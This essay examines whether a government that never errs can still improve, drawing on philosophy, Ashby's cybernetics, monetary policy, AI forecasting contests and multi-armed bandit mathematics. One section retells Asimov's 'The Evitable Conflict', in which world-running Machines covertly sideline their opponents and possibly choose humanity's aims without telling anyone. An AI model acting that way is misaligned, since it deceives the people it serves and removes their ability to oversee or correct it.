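# Optimal-Outcome Governance and the Value of Learning from Mistakes

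## What "never errs" can mean, and why mistakes might matter

Optimal-outcome governance is government judged only by whether its decisions produce the best results, whoever or whatever makes them. Much of the current interest in it comes from automated governance, in which software makes public decisions or effectively determines them. The United Arab Emirates has a plan for AI-run public services, and some writers defend a handoff, the deliberate transfer of most important decisions from humans to AI systems. Critics respond that a society that can no longer make mistakes with real consequences loses its means of improving, or loses something worth having for its own sake.

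In a hypothetical city, one software system sets welfare benefits, runs the buses and trains, and decides where the police patrol. Benefits go to the people who need them, trains are rarely late and crime is low. When somebody complains, an inquiry finds that the system did as well as anyone could have. The council stopped debating transport years ago because there was nothing left to debate. Some visitors would be eager to move there, while others would feel that the residents had lost something but would have trouble saying what.

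Part of the difficulty is that "cannot fault" is ambiguous. Residents may find no fault because there is none, or because they have no way of finding one.

An error is a choice that turns out worse, by the relevant standard, than another choice available at the time. If the system sends a bus down one street when another would have served more riders, that is an error even if nobody notices. A consequential error is one that harms real people, such as a bad route that makes riders late for work rather than one tested only in a simulation. Institutional learning is a lasting change in an institution's rules or practice that comes from evidence about its past results. A new rule for planning routes qualifies if evidence of empty buses led to it, but a refund to one passenger does not.

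Psychologists who study mistakes at work use a narrower definition of error than the comparative one. In *Inducing Error Management Culture*, Klamar, Horvath and colleagues (2022) define an error as an unintentional deviation from a goal, rule or standard. They distinguish errors from their consequences and from inefficiency, where people reach the goal but spend more time or resources than they needed to. The comparative definition counts inefficiency as error, because a more efficient option was available. It also counts a choice that met its goal and broke no rule if there was a better alternative.

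### Bad decisions and unlucky ones

A sensible decision can be an error in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in its discussion of moral theories that judge acts by their consequences. Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Almost anything else Alice could have done would have turned out better, yet she decided well given what she knew. Some utilitarians accept that she acted wrongly but say she deserves no blame. Others judge an act by the consequences a person could have foreseen, and on their view she did nothing wrong.

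Alice could at least hope that her choice was the best one. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which even that hope is missing. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but certainly won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If B is the cure, objectivists must say that B is right, because they hold that the right act is the one that would actually have the best consequences. Prospectivists, who ask what it would be rational to choose given the limits of what Jill can know, say that A is right. Most people would want Jill to prescribe A, although she knows in advance that it is not the best of the three. She would be making an error on purpose, because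 choosing either B or C would be reckless.

Mason sides with the prospectivists, while noting that some philosophers still insist that the right choice is the drug that is in fact best. Mason also explains that people keep using the objective verdict after the event because they want to learn from their mistakes. If Jill later finds out that blood type determines which drug cures, she will naturally say that B would have been the right one, and what she has learned will help her next patient.

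It is hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart pain has a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, though the odds were the same in both versions.

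That result was open to doubt because it came from only 20 raters, each of whom saw both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) removed most of the doubt by repeating the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap was larger this time. When the physician had decided, the ratings were 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. The gap was somewhat smaller, but still present, among people who said that outcomes should not count.

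An outcome can improve later decisions of the same kind, provided that the odds were uncertain to begin with. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with a deck of cards. Someone who doesn't know how many of the cards are red learns a little from every draw, but someone who knows that the deck is an ordinary one, and puts each card back, learns nothing. Alice's misfortune is much like a draw from the ordinary deck, since everybody already knew that buses very occasionally crash. Giving drug B to its first patient would be like a draw from the unknown deck, but the patient might die.

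### Three societies that never err

The faultless city could be any of three quite different places.

A society that never errs could be all-knowing, meaning that it already knows the best choice every time. This requires knowing more than the odds. Doctors there know that B is the cure, and Alice knows which bus will crash. Nothing that happens surprises anyone, so people learn nothing new from outcomes.

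It could be a greedy society. Computer scientists call a rule greedy when it always takes the option that looks best now and never explores, meaning that it never chooses an option partly to learn from the result. Greedy doctors prescribe drug A to every patient. Every prescription is an error, although nobody could fault it on the available evidence. Prospectivists don't quite recommend this, since they can count learning among a choice's expected benefits and may sometimes favour a choice that looks worse today.

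"Never errs" could also describe an on-target society, which always hits its stated targets, such as trains arriving within two minutes of the timetable and benefit claims getting an answer within five days. Such a society makes no errors by the psychologists' definition, because it never deviates from a goal, but it may make them daily by the comparative definition. For example, a benefits office can meet its five-day target by rejecting every claim that would take longer to assess.

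To someone at a bus stop, the three societies look much the same, and an inquiry into a complaint would clear the system in each. It would find that no better choice existed in the all-knowing society, that nobody could have known of one in the greedy society, and that the targets were met in the on-target society. Whether a society that never errs can still improve may depend on which kind it is. An all-knowing society has no better choices left to discover, while a greedy one may have many but no occasion to find them. How much an on-target society can improve depends on where its targets came from and who can change them.

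### Errors as information, and the freedom to make them

People who defend mistakes often conflate two claims. The first is that errors are useful because people learn from them. Tocqueville's praise of Americans for making mistakes they could repair fits this claim, since the good of such a mistake lies in what follows it. The second is that the freedom to err has final value, meaning value for its own sake rather than for what it leads to. On that view, a life or a society that people steer for themselves, sometimes badly, has something that a perfectly steered one lacks, even if the bad steering never teaches anyone anything.

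Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the other. Klamar and colleagues put 136 students into small teams, nearly all with three members, and had them rank 15 pieces of equipment by their importance for survival on the moon, and then at sea. They told some teams to make errors and learn from them, and the rest to avoid errors. A second experiment used a creative task. The instructions changed how the teams saw their own attitude to errors. Neither experiment found that this attitude directly affected performance, but the second found an indirect effect through communication within the team. Earlier field studies had linked a tolerant handling of errors to profitability, innovation and safety in companies.

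These results are mixed on whether tolerating errors improves performance, and they are not evidence about whether the freedom to err is valuable for its own sake. If the tolerant teams had done twice as well, someone who values that freedom for itself would have gained no new reason to do so. If they had done far worse, that person would have usefully learned that the freedom has serious drawbacks, but not that it is worthless. Likewise, if people refused to move to the faultless city after hearing that they would be healthier and richer there, their refusal might show that they cared about more than health and money, but not that people learn from mistakes.

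Arguments need to be sorted in the same way. Kobayashi (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, holds that all knowledge is provisional, including AI's, because AI also learns from data. Kobayashi thinks human and machine fallibility is probably the fundamental reason society should be free. Drawing on Hannah Arendt's account of totalitarianism, in which absolute faith in an infallible leader was the driving force, Kobayashi argues that people who think everyone is fallible have no reason to give up their own will to a ruler. This argument depends entirely on the premise that nobody is reliably right, even though it sounds like a defence of freedom for its own sake. It would therefore fail in an all-knowing society, whereas someone who believed freedom had final value would still object.

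Supporters of optimal-outcome governance can consistently accept that errors are useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a standard of what is right from a procedure for deciding. Total return is the standard of a good investment, for example, but the best procedure may still be to buy an index fund and stop calculating. Similarly, results could be the only test of a government even if the best way to get good results involved elections, pilot schemes and many local mistakes. It is harder for these supporters to accept that erring has final value, meaning value for its own sake. Some would still do so by counting the freedom to err among the things that make a result good. The dispute is then over how much weight that freedom should have against health, safety and income.

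### Better means and better aims

Improvement is ambiguous too. It can mean that a city's residents get more of what they already want (better means) or that they come to want something better (better aims).

The standard illustration of single-loop learning is a thermostat that turns the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees. Argyris (1977) used this example in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* because no one questions the program the thermostat follows. He thought most learning in organisations was single-loop. The explainer *What is Double-Loop Learning?* describes double-loop learning as changing the objectives themselves. In the thermostat example, somebody would ask whether 68 degrees is the right temperature, or whether anyone still uses the room.

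The political scientist Peter Hall made a finer division for governments. In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), a study of British economic policy, he distinguished changes in a policy's settings, its instruments, and the hierarchy of goals behind it. The faultless city changes a setting if it raises its bus fare, and an instrument if it drops fares and charges motorists to pay for the buses. It changes its goals if it decides that transport exists to get poor residents to work rather than to keep traffic moving, and it must then rethink the fare, the charge and the timetable. Hall observed that changes in goals are relatively rare. He also warned that learning need not improve policy, since governments, like children, can pick up bad habits from experience. Even plentiful errors and good records therefore do not guarantee improvement.

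Policy goals may change by the same process as other parts of policy. Baumgartner (2013), in *Ideas and Policy Change*, compared the distributions of budget changes at three levels of aggregation and found them similar enough to suggest that one process produces all of Hall's kinds of change. If so, whatever stops a city from adjusting its bus fares in light of experience may also stop it from reconsidering the purpose of its bus service.

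Mistaken aims are even harder to spot than mistaken means, because we usually find errors by comparing results with the aim, and here the aim itself is wrong. If a police force aims to maximise arrests and does so flawlessly, its record will show no errors when judged by that aim. Philosophers disagree about whether some aims are truly better or only different, but people certainly come to regret aims they have achieved.

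### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov explored most of this in his 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict." It is set in 2052, when four giant computers called the Machines run the world economy, one for each region of the Earth. Famine and unemployment have ended. Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and output drops at a mercury mine in Spain. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, brings in the robot psychologist Susan Calvin to find out why.

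The obvious explanations fail. No human can check the Machines' circuits, because each generation helped design the next, ten times over. False data cannot get in, because a Machine rejects any figure that is inconsistent with the rest of its data. Byerley concludes that members of the Society for Humanity, a movement hostile to the Machines, are ignoring instructions in order to discredit them. Calvin replies that disobedience would make no difference, because a Machine takes an executive's habit of disobeying into account and adjusts its next instruction so that the disobedient act produces the right result. As a result, an executive who trusts his own judgement never learns how good it was.

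Calvin's own theory is that nothing has gone wrong. She reasons that the Machines must prevent harm to humanity, and that humanity would suffer most from losing the Machines, so they are easing their opponents out of positions of influence with as little damage as they can. The surplus steel is an error by the economy's declared aims but a success by the aim Calvin attributes to the Machines. She admits that this is a guess, and no one in the story can test it, because the Machine's only comment on the steel is that "the matter admits of no explanation", which a broken Machine might also have said. Calvin goes further and suggests that humanity does not know what is good for it. Farming villages might suit it better than cities, she says, and the Machines may be taking it there without saying so, in which case they are choosing the aims as well as the means.

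Readers disagree about where Asimov stood. Deseret News (2026), in a retelling, points out that Byerley calls the outcome horrible and Calvin calls it wonderful, and that the story ends there. Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, sees in the story the beginnings of Asimov's lasting sympathy for central control, even against humanity's own inclinations. He quotes a 1987 editorial in which Asimov preferred "the distant bureaucrat" to "the neighborhood bully". The editorial makes Reger's reading plausible, though Asimov wrote it 37 years after the story.

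Each defence of error has a spokesman among the characters. Hiram Mackenzie, who administers the northern region, thinks people remain necessary because they find new data and think of new questions. He cites cotton buyers, who can grade a tuft by feel but cannot explain how, so there is no data to give the Machine. This argument for human usefulness would fail if a Machine learned to grade cotton. Byerley's objection would still stand, because by the end he agrees that the Machines' answers are correct but is horrified that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that mankind never had a say, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war and economic forces it did not understand.

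## How successful control removes the information it needs

Asimov's Machines kept the world economy steady by adjusting for anything that might upset it, including disobedience by the people who took their instructions. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how well any regulator of that kind could perform. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In Ashby's scheme, something disturbs a system, a regulator responds, and the disturbance and the response together determine the outcome. A thermostat, a driver and a central bank are all regulators in this sense.

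A good regulator leaves a record that reveals little about the disturbances it faced. In a passage reproduced on the blog Inquiry Into Inquiry, Ashby imagines testing two water baths for a day against similar heat and cold to decide which to buy. He picks the one whose temperature record contains no information about the heat and cold that reached it.

Losing information about errors does no harm if the regulator has another source of information. Anticipatory control means correcting a system by measuring or predicting a disturbance before it causes an error, as when a mouse sees a cat coming and reaches its hole before the cat strikes. Feedback control means correcting a system by responding to its observed errors. If somebody lowers a cold flask into a water bath, the thermostat does nothing until the water starts to cool. People who move to high altitudes grow more red blood cells only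 after their tissues have run short of oxygen.

Ashby argued that feedback control can never be perfect. The regulator gets all its information through the outcome, so the steadier it holds the outcome, the less information it gets. If it held the outcome completely constant, it would have nothing to respond to.

### A proof with three numbers

A small case is enough to prove this. Let the disturbance D and the response R each be 0, 1 or 2. The outcome is E = D − R (mod 3), so −1 counts as 2 and −2 counts as 1. The target is E = 0.

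| | R = 0 | R = 1 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | E = 0 | E = 2 | E = 1 |
| D = 1 | E = 1 | E = 0 | E = 2 |
| D = 2 | E = 2 | E = 1 | E = 0 |

If the regulator can detect D, it sets R = D and the outcome is always 0.

If the regulator can detect only E, its response must be a function of E, R(E). Then E = D − R(E), and so D = E + R(E) (mod 3). D can therefore be calculated from E, which means that two different disturbances can never lead to the same outcome. Three disturbances must produce three outcomes, as many as if the regulator did nothing. Under the rule R = E, for example, disturbances of 0, 1 and 2 lead to outcomes of 0, 2 and 1, so the rule swaps two errors without removing either.

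The proof assumes that the response and the outcome happen together, but in most real feedback the regulator responds only after an outcome. Suppose the regulator adds each error to its next response. If D has been 0 for a while, then changes to 1 and stays there, the outcomes run 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, because the regulator corrects the error on the next turn. But if D changes at random on every turn, the response is always one turn late, and the outcomes vary no less than they would without the regulator. Feedback works against disturbances that last longer than the regulator takes to respond.

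Regulation by error also works best when harm comes in degrees. Ashby pointed out that an animal passes through many stages of dehydration before it dies of thirst, so one that turns back halfway survives, though in discomfort. Small errors give the regulator the information it needs to prevent large ones.

These errors can be very small. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple feedback controller facing a randomly drifting disturbance, which varied 23 times as much as the remaining error. A supporter of optimal-outcome governance could accept Ashby's theorem without much concern, since a government whose errors were a twenty-third the size of its problems would be a very good one.

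However, Kennaway's controller responded in about a hundredth of a second to a disturbance that took about a second to change. When actions take time to have an effect, a controller of this type must react more weakly to remain stable. The greatest safe strength of its reaction is roughly one divided by the delay. Public policies can take years to have an effect, so a government that relies on feedback alone must either react gently and accept larger errors or risk overshooting.

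### Friedman's thermostat

Successful control also misleads outside observers. In Kennaway's simulation, the controller's action directly affected the outcome, yet the correlation between them was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between the action and the disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance reached the controller only through the outcome. An observer who inferred causes from correlations would conclude that the controller had no effect on the outcome.

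Economists know this problem as Milton Friedman's thermostat. *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003) compares American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with no thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a fairly good one. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had learned to offset changes in velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. While velocity rose between 1988 and 1997, the bank held money supply growth to 3.2% a year. When velocity then fell, the bank let the money supply grow by 7.5% a year. Inflation stayed fairly low and steady throughout. Someone who saw only the money and inflation figures might conclude that the central bank could more than double money growth without affecting prices, which is almost the opposite of what Friedman believed.

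Friedman's column does not draw that inference, but the economist Nick Rowe does, using a different example in a blog post that Durusau (2012) quotes at length in *…Milton Friedman's thermostat*. A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a skilled driver on a hilly road. The pedal and the road go up and down but the speed never changes, so the passenger concludes that neither pedals nor hills affect speed. Better statistics would not help the passenger separate their effects, because the pedal always moves with the slope of the road.

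The driver knows what the pedal does. The danger is greater when the people in charge depend on the same signal as everyone else. *A hand on the thermostat* quotes a 2013 post in which Rowe suggested that this may have happened to central banks. They held inflation at 2% for so long that they may have made it stick there even in recessions, when a fall would have shown them that they needed to act.

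Successful prevention creates the same difficulty. Suppose the faultless city vaccinates nearly every child against measles and has had no case for 20 years. Parents see the sore arms and the occasional fever, but they have never seen measles. In the city's records, neither the vaccination rate nor the number of cases has changed, so there is no correlation between them. A councillor proposes to end the programme and spend the money elsewhere.

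The councillor's reasoning is reasonable. Countries were right to stop routine smallpox vaccination once the disease had died out worldwide. But a city with no measles would have the same records whether the vaccine was holding the disease back or the disease had gone for good, and it could safely stop vaccinating only in the second case.

### Where the information survives

The city can find out without stopping vaccination. It can check whether places with fewer vaccinated children have outbreaks, or test blood samples to see how many of its own residents are immune. Successful control removes information from the outcome, but the information may survive elsewhere, often in the regulator's own actions. For example, a heating bill shows that the winter was cold even if the room stayed at 20 degrees, at least to someone who already knows what heating does.

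Economists have had some success in detecting relationships that good policy hides. The Phillips curve is the tendency of inflation to rise as slack in the economy, meaning idle workers and factories, falls. By the 2010s it seemed to have weakened or vanished in many countries. In *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, McLeay and Tenreyro built a model in which the relationship always holds and showed that a good central bank would hide it. The bank cools the economy whenever inflation is about to rise above target, so the data can even show high inflation alongside high slack. After accounting for this, they found a robust Phillips curve in American data.

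One of McLeay and Tenreyro's methods for detecting the Phillips curve is to use regional figures. A central bank responds to national conditions, so a boom in one region can continue unchecked if the rest of the country isn't booming. Another method is to use the central bank's mistakes. When McLeay and Tenreyro add enough random policy errors to their model, the curve becomes visible again.

Rowe, however, insists that watching a bad driver does not help. A driver who underestimates hills will press the accelerator on the way up, but not far enough, so the car slows down. The passenger would see the pedal go down and the speed fall, and would conclude that the pedal is a brake.

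These two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. The bad driver's errors depend on the hills, so the effect of the pedal is still mixed with the effect of the slope. The errors that McLeay and Tenreyro find useful are unrelated to the disturbance, as when a driver's foot slips on a flat road. Some errors are therefore much more informative than others. A government that always does too little in a crisis may have a long record of errors and still not know whether its policies work.

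### Acting before the error

A government can escape Ashby's limit most directly by acting before errors occur. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, called control by error primitive and "demonstrably inferior". In their example, a cow's brain has a centre that increases heat production when the blood cools. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its blood temperature rises without falling first. The brain centre acts only as a reserve. A regulator that gets its information from the cause of a disturbance can in principle be perfect, as the rule R = D was in the case with three numbers.

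This is a strong argument for optimal-outcome governance. If a city can detect the first signs of an epidemic in its sewage, the health department can learn of it without anyone falling ill. Defenders of error cannot use Ashby's theorem against such a government.

But anticipation has its own requirements, including a sufficient range of responses. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, if each disturbance needs a different response, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. If the regulator in the three-number case had only two responses, at least two different outcomes would occur however well it foresaw D. Ashby concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to that of one man, though he added that the future would have to test this. The law counts in favour of automated governance, because software that handles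 every benefit claim separately has far more responses than a minister does.

Anticipation also requires a model. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible. They measure predictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more scattered. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state of the system.

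To prove it, they suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways, with different outcomes. It could then shift some probability towards whichever outcome was already more common overall. This would make outcomes more predictable, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a particular state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator can always use just one of them.

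The theorem is weaker than the paper's title. A "model" here can be just a list that pairs each state with a response, and some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, although Conant and Ashby consider them needlessly complicated. They also judge success by how constant the outcome is, not by whether it is beneficial, so a railway on which every train arrived exactly one hour late would pass their test.

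A more serious problem is that the list can go out of date. Conant and Ashby say that a regulator needs a changing model if the system changes, but their theorem does not cover how the regulator would detect the change. Suppose each response in the three-number case starts to have twice its old effect, so that E = D − 2R (mod 3). The old rule, R = D, now gives outcomes of 0, 2 and 1 for disturbances of 0, 1 and 2. A new rule, R = 2D (mod 3), would make control perfect again. But the change affects E and not D, so a regulator that observes only D will keep using the old rule indefinitely unless someone checks E.

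Supporters of anticipation could reply that the city should also monitor its own tools, just as mechanics test brakes before anyone drives the car. Such tests would catch many changes without harming anybody, but only changes that somebody had thought to test for. The cow's reserve covers chills that its skin fails to detect, and for a similar reason the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wanted societies to stay good at recovering from surprises.

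### Probing a system that works

Some changes would not show up in E either. If a room has stayed at the right temperature all summer with the heating off, nobody knows whether the boiler still works.

Control engineers deal with this by probing, which means changing an action slightly to observe the effect. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum developed the idea around 1960 under the name dual control. The controller is adaptive, meaning that it revises its model as it runs. Each of its actions both steers the system and produces information about how the system responds. These two functions can conflict, because the action that steers best today may produce no information.

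Suppose that changing an action by an amount u changes the outcome by b × u, plus some random noise, and that b is unknown. If u is always zero, the outcomes contain only noise and the controller learns nothing about b, however long it waits. If the controller makes n changes of size u, its estimate of b has a typical error of σ / (u√n), where σ is the typical size of the noise. If the changes are half as large, the controller needs four times as many to estimate b with the same accuracy.

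Probes can therefore be very gentle when they can be repeated often. A city could randomly lengthen or shorten its green lights by two seconds, thousands of times a week, and learn much about traffic before any driver noticed. Such probes are also unrelated to the disturbance, which makes them the most informative kind of error. Kennaway likewise notes that deliberate experiments can reveal causes that correlations hide. For example, if a passenger pulls lightly on the handbrake and the car does not slow down, something must be compensating for the drag.

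Vaccination is much harder to probe. The city could suspend the programme in one district to see whether measles returned, but this would harm the children who caught it. Even when each probe is harmless on its own, exploration requires some sacrifice, and a greedy society that refuses to make it may never find out that its model has become inaccurate.

### What forecasting contests show

A government with good enough foresight would need fewer probes, and AI forecasting has improved very quickly. In September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. One question in the contest was whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction.

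Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more controlled comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, the best humans still have a slight edge, since four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

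Forecasting bots can also learn from errors that hurt nobody. Developers give a bot only the information that was available before some past event, ask for a forecast, compare it with what happened, and adjust the bot. A human forecaster who knows the result cannot forget it and try again. These bots have become about as good as the best human forecasters largely without making consequential errors, which challenges the view that learning requires such errors.

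However, they have mostly learned to predict what will happen, while a government choosing between policies needs to know what would happen under each of them. Rowe's passenger could win a contest to predict the car's speed by giving the same answer every minute, and still have no idea what would happen if the driver's foot came off the pedal. The same problem arises with inflation. McLeay and Tenreyro cite several studies in which simple statistical formulas forecast inflation well without using slack. Those formulas work only as long as the central bank keeps doing its job, and they can't be used to predict what would happen if it stopped.

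Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, describes how researchers are trying to close this gap. The first step is conditional questions, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such questions about a year earlier, the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expect gradual improvement but believe AIs are still behind the best human forecasters on these questions.

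Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. A bad economy may cause voters to elect the opposition and then persist after the election. A forecaster would be right to say that a bad economy is more likely if the opposition wins, even though electing the opposition did no damage. An AI could try to isolate the election's effect by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing those that differ only in who wins. At least one company does something similar, but no study has shown how well it works.

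Such answers are difficult to check, because only one side wins each election and nobody sees what the other would have done. The institute's researchers are therefore testing AIs on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, as many times as they like. Although the game has fixed rules, unlike a real city, these tests should show whether AIs can tell causes from correlations at all.

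Forecasters have so far struggled most when the world was changing fast. They usually start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little for current conditions. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters, both human and AI, used methods like these and gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one in September. Policies without precedent are hard to forecast for the same reason, because there is no past frequency to start from. Forecasts of long-range effects are even harder to test, since a change to schools or pensions may take 50 years to show its full results, and few researchers are willing to wait that long to score a forecast.

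## The price of finding a better policy

When a government cannot forecast what a new policy will do, it can try the policy on some people and count the results. If the new policy turns out to be worse than the old one, those people are worse off, but everyone else learns from the result. Statisticians study this trade-off through the multi-armed bandit problem, named after an imaginary slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. A player who pulls one arm does not see what the others would have paid. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) gives a medical example, in which doctors have several treatments of unknown efficacy and a long line of patients. The same mathematics applies to a government choosing between policies, with each policy as an arm and each person as a pull.

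The usual measure of performance is regret, the total shortfall from not having chosen the best option every time. If the best programme helps 60% of people and a city gives 1,000 people one that helps 50%, its regret is 100 successes. Regret is calculated from success rates, not actual outcomes, so a city that always used the best programme would have no regret even if the programme happened to help unusually few people.

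### An old programme and a new one

Suppose the faultless city runs a job-training programme, and it knows from long experience that the programme helps 50% of the people who take it. A new programme costs the same, but nobody knows its success rate. A million people will take one programme or the other, and the city sees each person's result before it places the next.

A greedy city always chooses the programme with the higher estimated success rate. At first, it treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for the new programme. After s successes and f failures, its estimate is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). This starts at 50% and falls below 50% only when failures outnumber successes. If ties go to the new programme, the city uses it until failures first outnumber successes. It then returns to the old programme for good, because the old programme's results cannot change its estimate of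 the new one.

This works well if the new programme helps only 40% of people. Each person adds, on average, 0.2 more failures than successes, so failures outnumber successes after an average of five people. Each person's chance of success is 10 percentage points lower than under the old programme, so the expected loss is 0.5 successes.

If the new programme helps 60% of people, the same rule is a disaster. Let a be the probability that failures ever outnumber successes. There is a 40% chance that the first person fails, in which case the city gives up at once. If the first person succeeds, the balance must later fall by one twice, which has a probability of a × a. So

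a = 0.4 + 0.6a²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the correct one is 2/3 because a programme that succeeds more often than it fails has some chance of staying ahead forever. The city therefore abandons the better programme two times out of three, usually after only a few people, and then loses an average of a tenth of a success for each person who follows. The expected loss is two-thirds of 100,000, or about 66,700 successes.

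The city could instead commit to a pilot, giving the new programme to the first 500 people and then choosing whichever programme looks better. (Unlike most real pilots, this one needs no comparison group, because the city already knows how well the old programme works.) If the true rate is 40%, the pilot produces on average 500 × 0.1 = 50 fewer successes than the old programme would have. If the true rate is 60%, the participants get the better programme, and the chance that their results make it look worse than the old one is only a few in a million.

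| Expected successes lost, out of a million people | New programme helps 40% | New programme helps 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy city | 0.5 | about 66,700 |
| City with a 500-person pilot | about 50 | less than 1 |

The city does not know which column applies. On average across all the success rates it initially considered equally likely, the greedy rule loses about 28,400 successes and the pilot loses about 310. The greedy rule therefore does badly even by the city's own initial beliefs. A pilot of about 1,000 people would do slightly better, losing about 250. In this example, the best size for a fixed pilot is roughly the square root of the number of people who will take a programme.

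The greedy city never finds out what it has lost, because the old programme keeps helping 50% of people, as expected. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes this trap using a decoy, a false picture of the world in which an inferior option is the best one and gives the same results as it does in reality. In the 60% case, the decoy is a world where the new programme helps only 40%. The old programme helps 50% in both worlds, so the city could not tell them apart however many results it collected from that programme.

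Slivkins and colleagues proved that, when there are finitely many possible worlds, a greedy rule is safe from getting stuck only if there is no decoy. For example, if the city knew that the two programmes' success rates added up to 110%, it could work out the new programme's rate by watching the old one, but such knowledge is rare. More data at the start helps, but Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Bandit Social Learning* that greedy rules can still fail when they begin with many results for each option.

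### The least a city can pay

Lai and Robbins worked out how little exploration a good rule can get away with. Their theorem covers rules that do well in every case, meaning that regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of decisions, T, whatever the true success rates are. When T is large, any such rule must use each inferior option at least about

ln T / KL

times on average. Here ln is the natural logarithm and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly an option's results reveal that it is inferior. If the inferior option has a success rate of p and the best option has a success rate of q, then

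KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the 40% case, each failure multiplies the odds that the rate is 40% rather than 50% by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each success multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. KL, the average logarithm of these factors, is about 0.0201, so the odds typically grow by about 2% per person. They reach T to one after ln T / KL people. For a million people, that is 13.8 / 0.0201, or about 686 trials, with about 69 lost successes.

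The city needs such strong evidence before rejecting the new programme because a wrong rejection harms everyone who comes later. Suppose the city used a rule that usually led it to drop the new programme after far fewer than 686 people. A programme slightly better than the old one would have a probability well above one in a million of producing the same poor results. The city would then reject that better programme too often, and each time most of a million people would get the old one instead.

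The 500-person pilot can beat this bound in the 40% case, where it loses only 50 successes, because it does not do well in every case. If the new programme helped 51% of people, the pilot would lead the city to reject it about 31% of the time, for an expected loss of about 3,100 successes. The chance of that mistake would be the same however many people the city went on to serve.

The minimum number of trials per person falls as the population grows. Serving two million people instead of one million adds only about 34 trials to the minimum. But small differences take many trials to detect, because inequalities in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) show that KL is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the two success rates. If the new programme helped 49% of people, the minimum would be about 69,000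 trials and 690 lost successes.

Lai and Robbins also devised rules that approach the minimum when T is large. Each option gets an upper confidence bound, which is roughly the highest success rate that is still plausible given its results. The city mostly uses the leading option, but it returns to another if that option's upper bound is at least as high as the leading option's estimated rate. An option with few trials has a high upper bound, so early bad luck doesn't exclude it forever. Robbins had earlier proposed a cruder method, in which the city tries each option at preset times that grow further apart.

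A planner who cares only about results, and who looks far enough ahead, will therefore make some choices that prove inferior. In the 40% case, every use of the new programme is a consequential error, yet a city that refused to risk such errors would do worse on average by its own standard. An optimal policy can include errors, and only an all-knowing society could be sure of a policy that was both optimal and free of error. This gives only modest support to defenders of error, since the minimum of 686 trials is less than 0.07% of the people in the example and does not excuse carelessness with the rest.

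Exploration also raises a question of fairness because, as Slivkins and colleagues note, it burdens people now while most of the benefit goes to people who come later. The first person in the pilot sacrifices nothing in expectation, because the city's estimates for the two programmes are equal. But if only 40 of the first 100 people succeed, the new programme looks about 10 percentage points worse, with about a 2% chance of being better. Continuing the pilot would then mean about 40 fewer successes among the other 400 participants, so that the city could be surer of its choice for the 999,500 people after them. Someone who judges governments only by results will probably accept this, but someone who thinks each person has a claim to the best available help may not. If a single failure could be fatal, counting successes is not enough to settle the question.

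### Learning without trying

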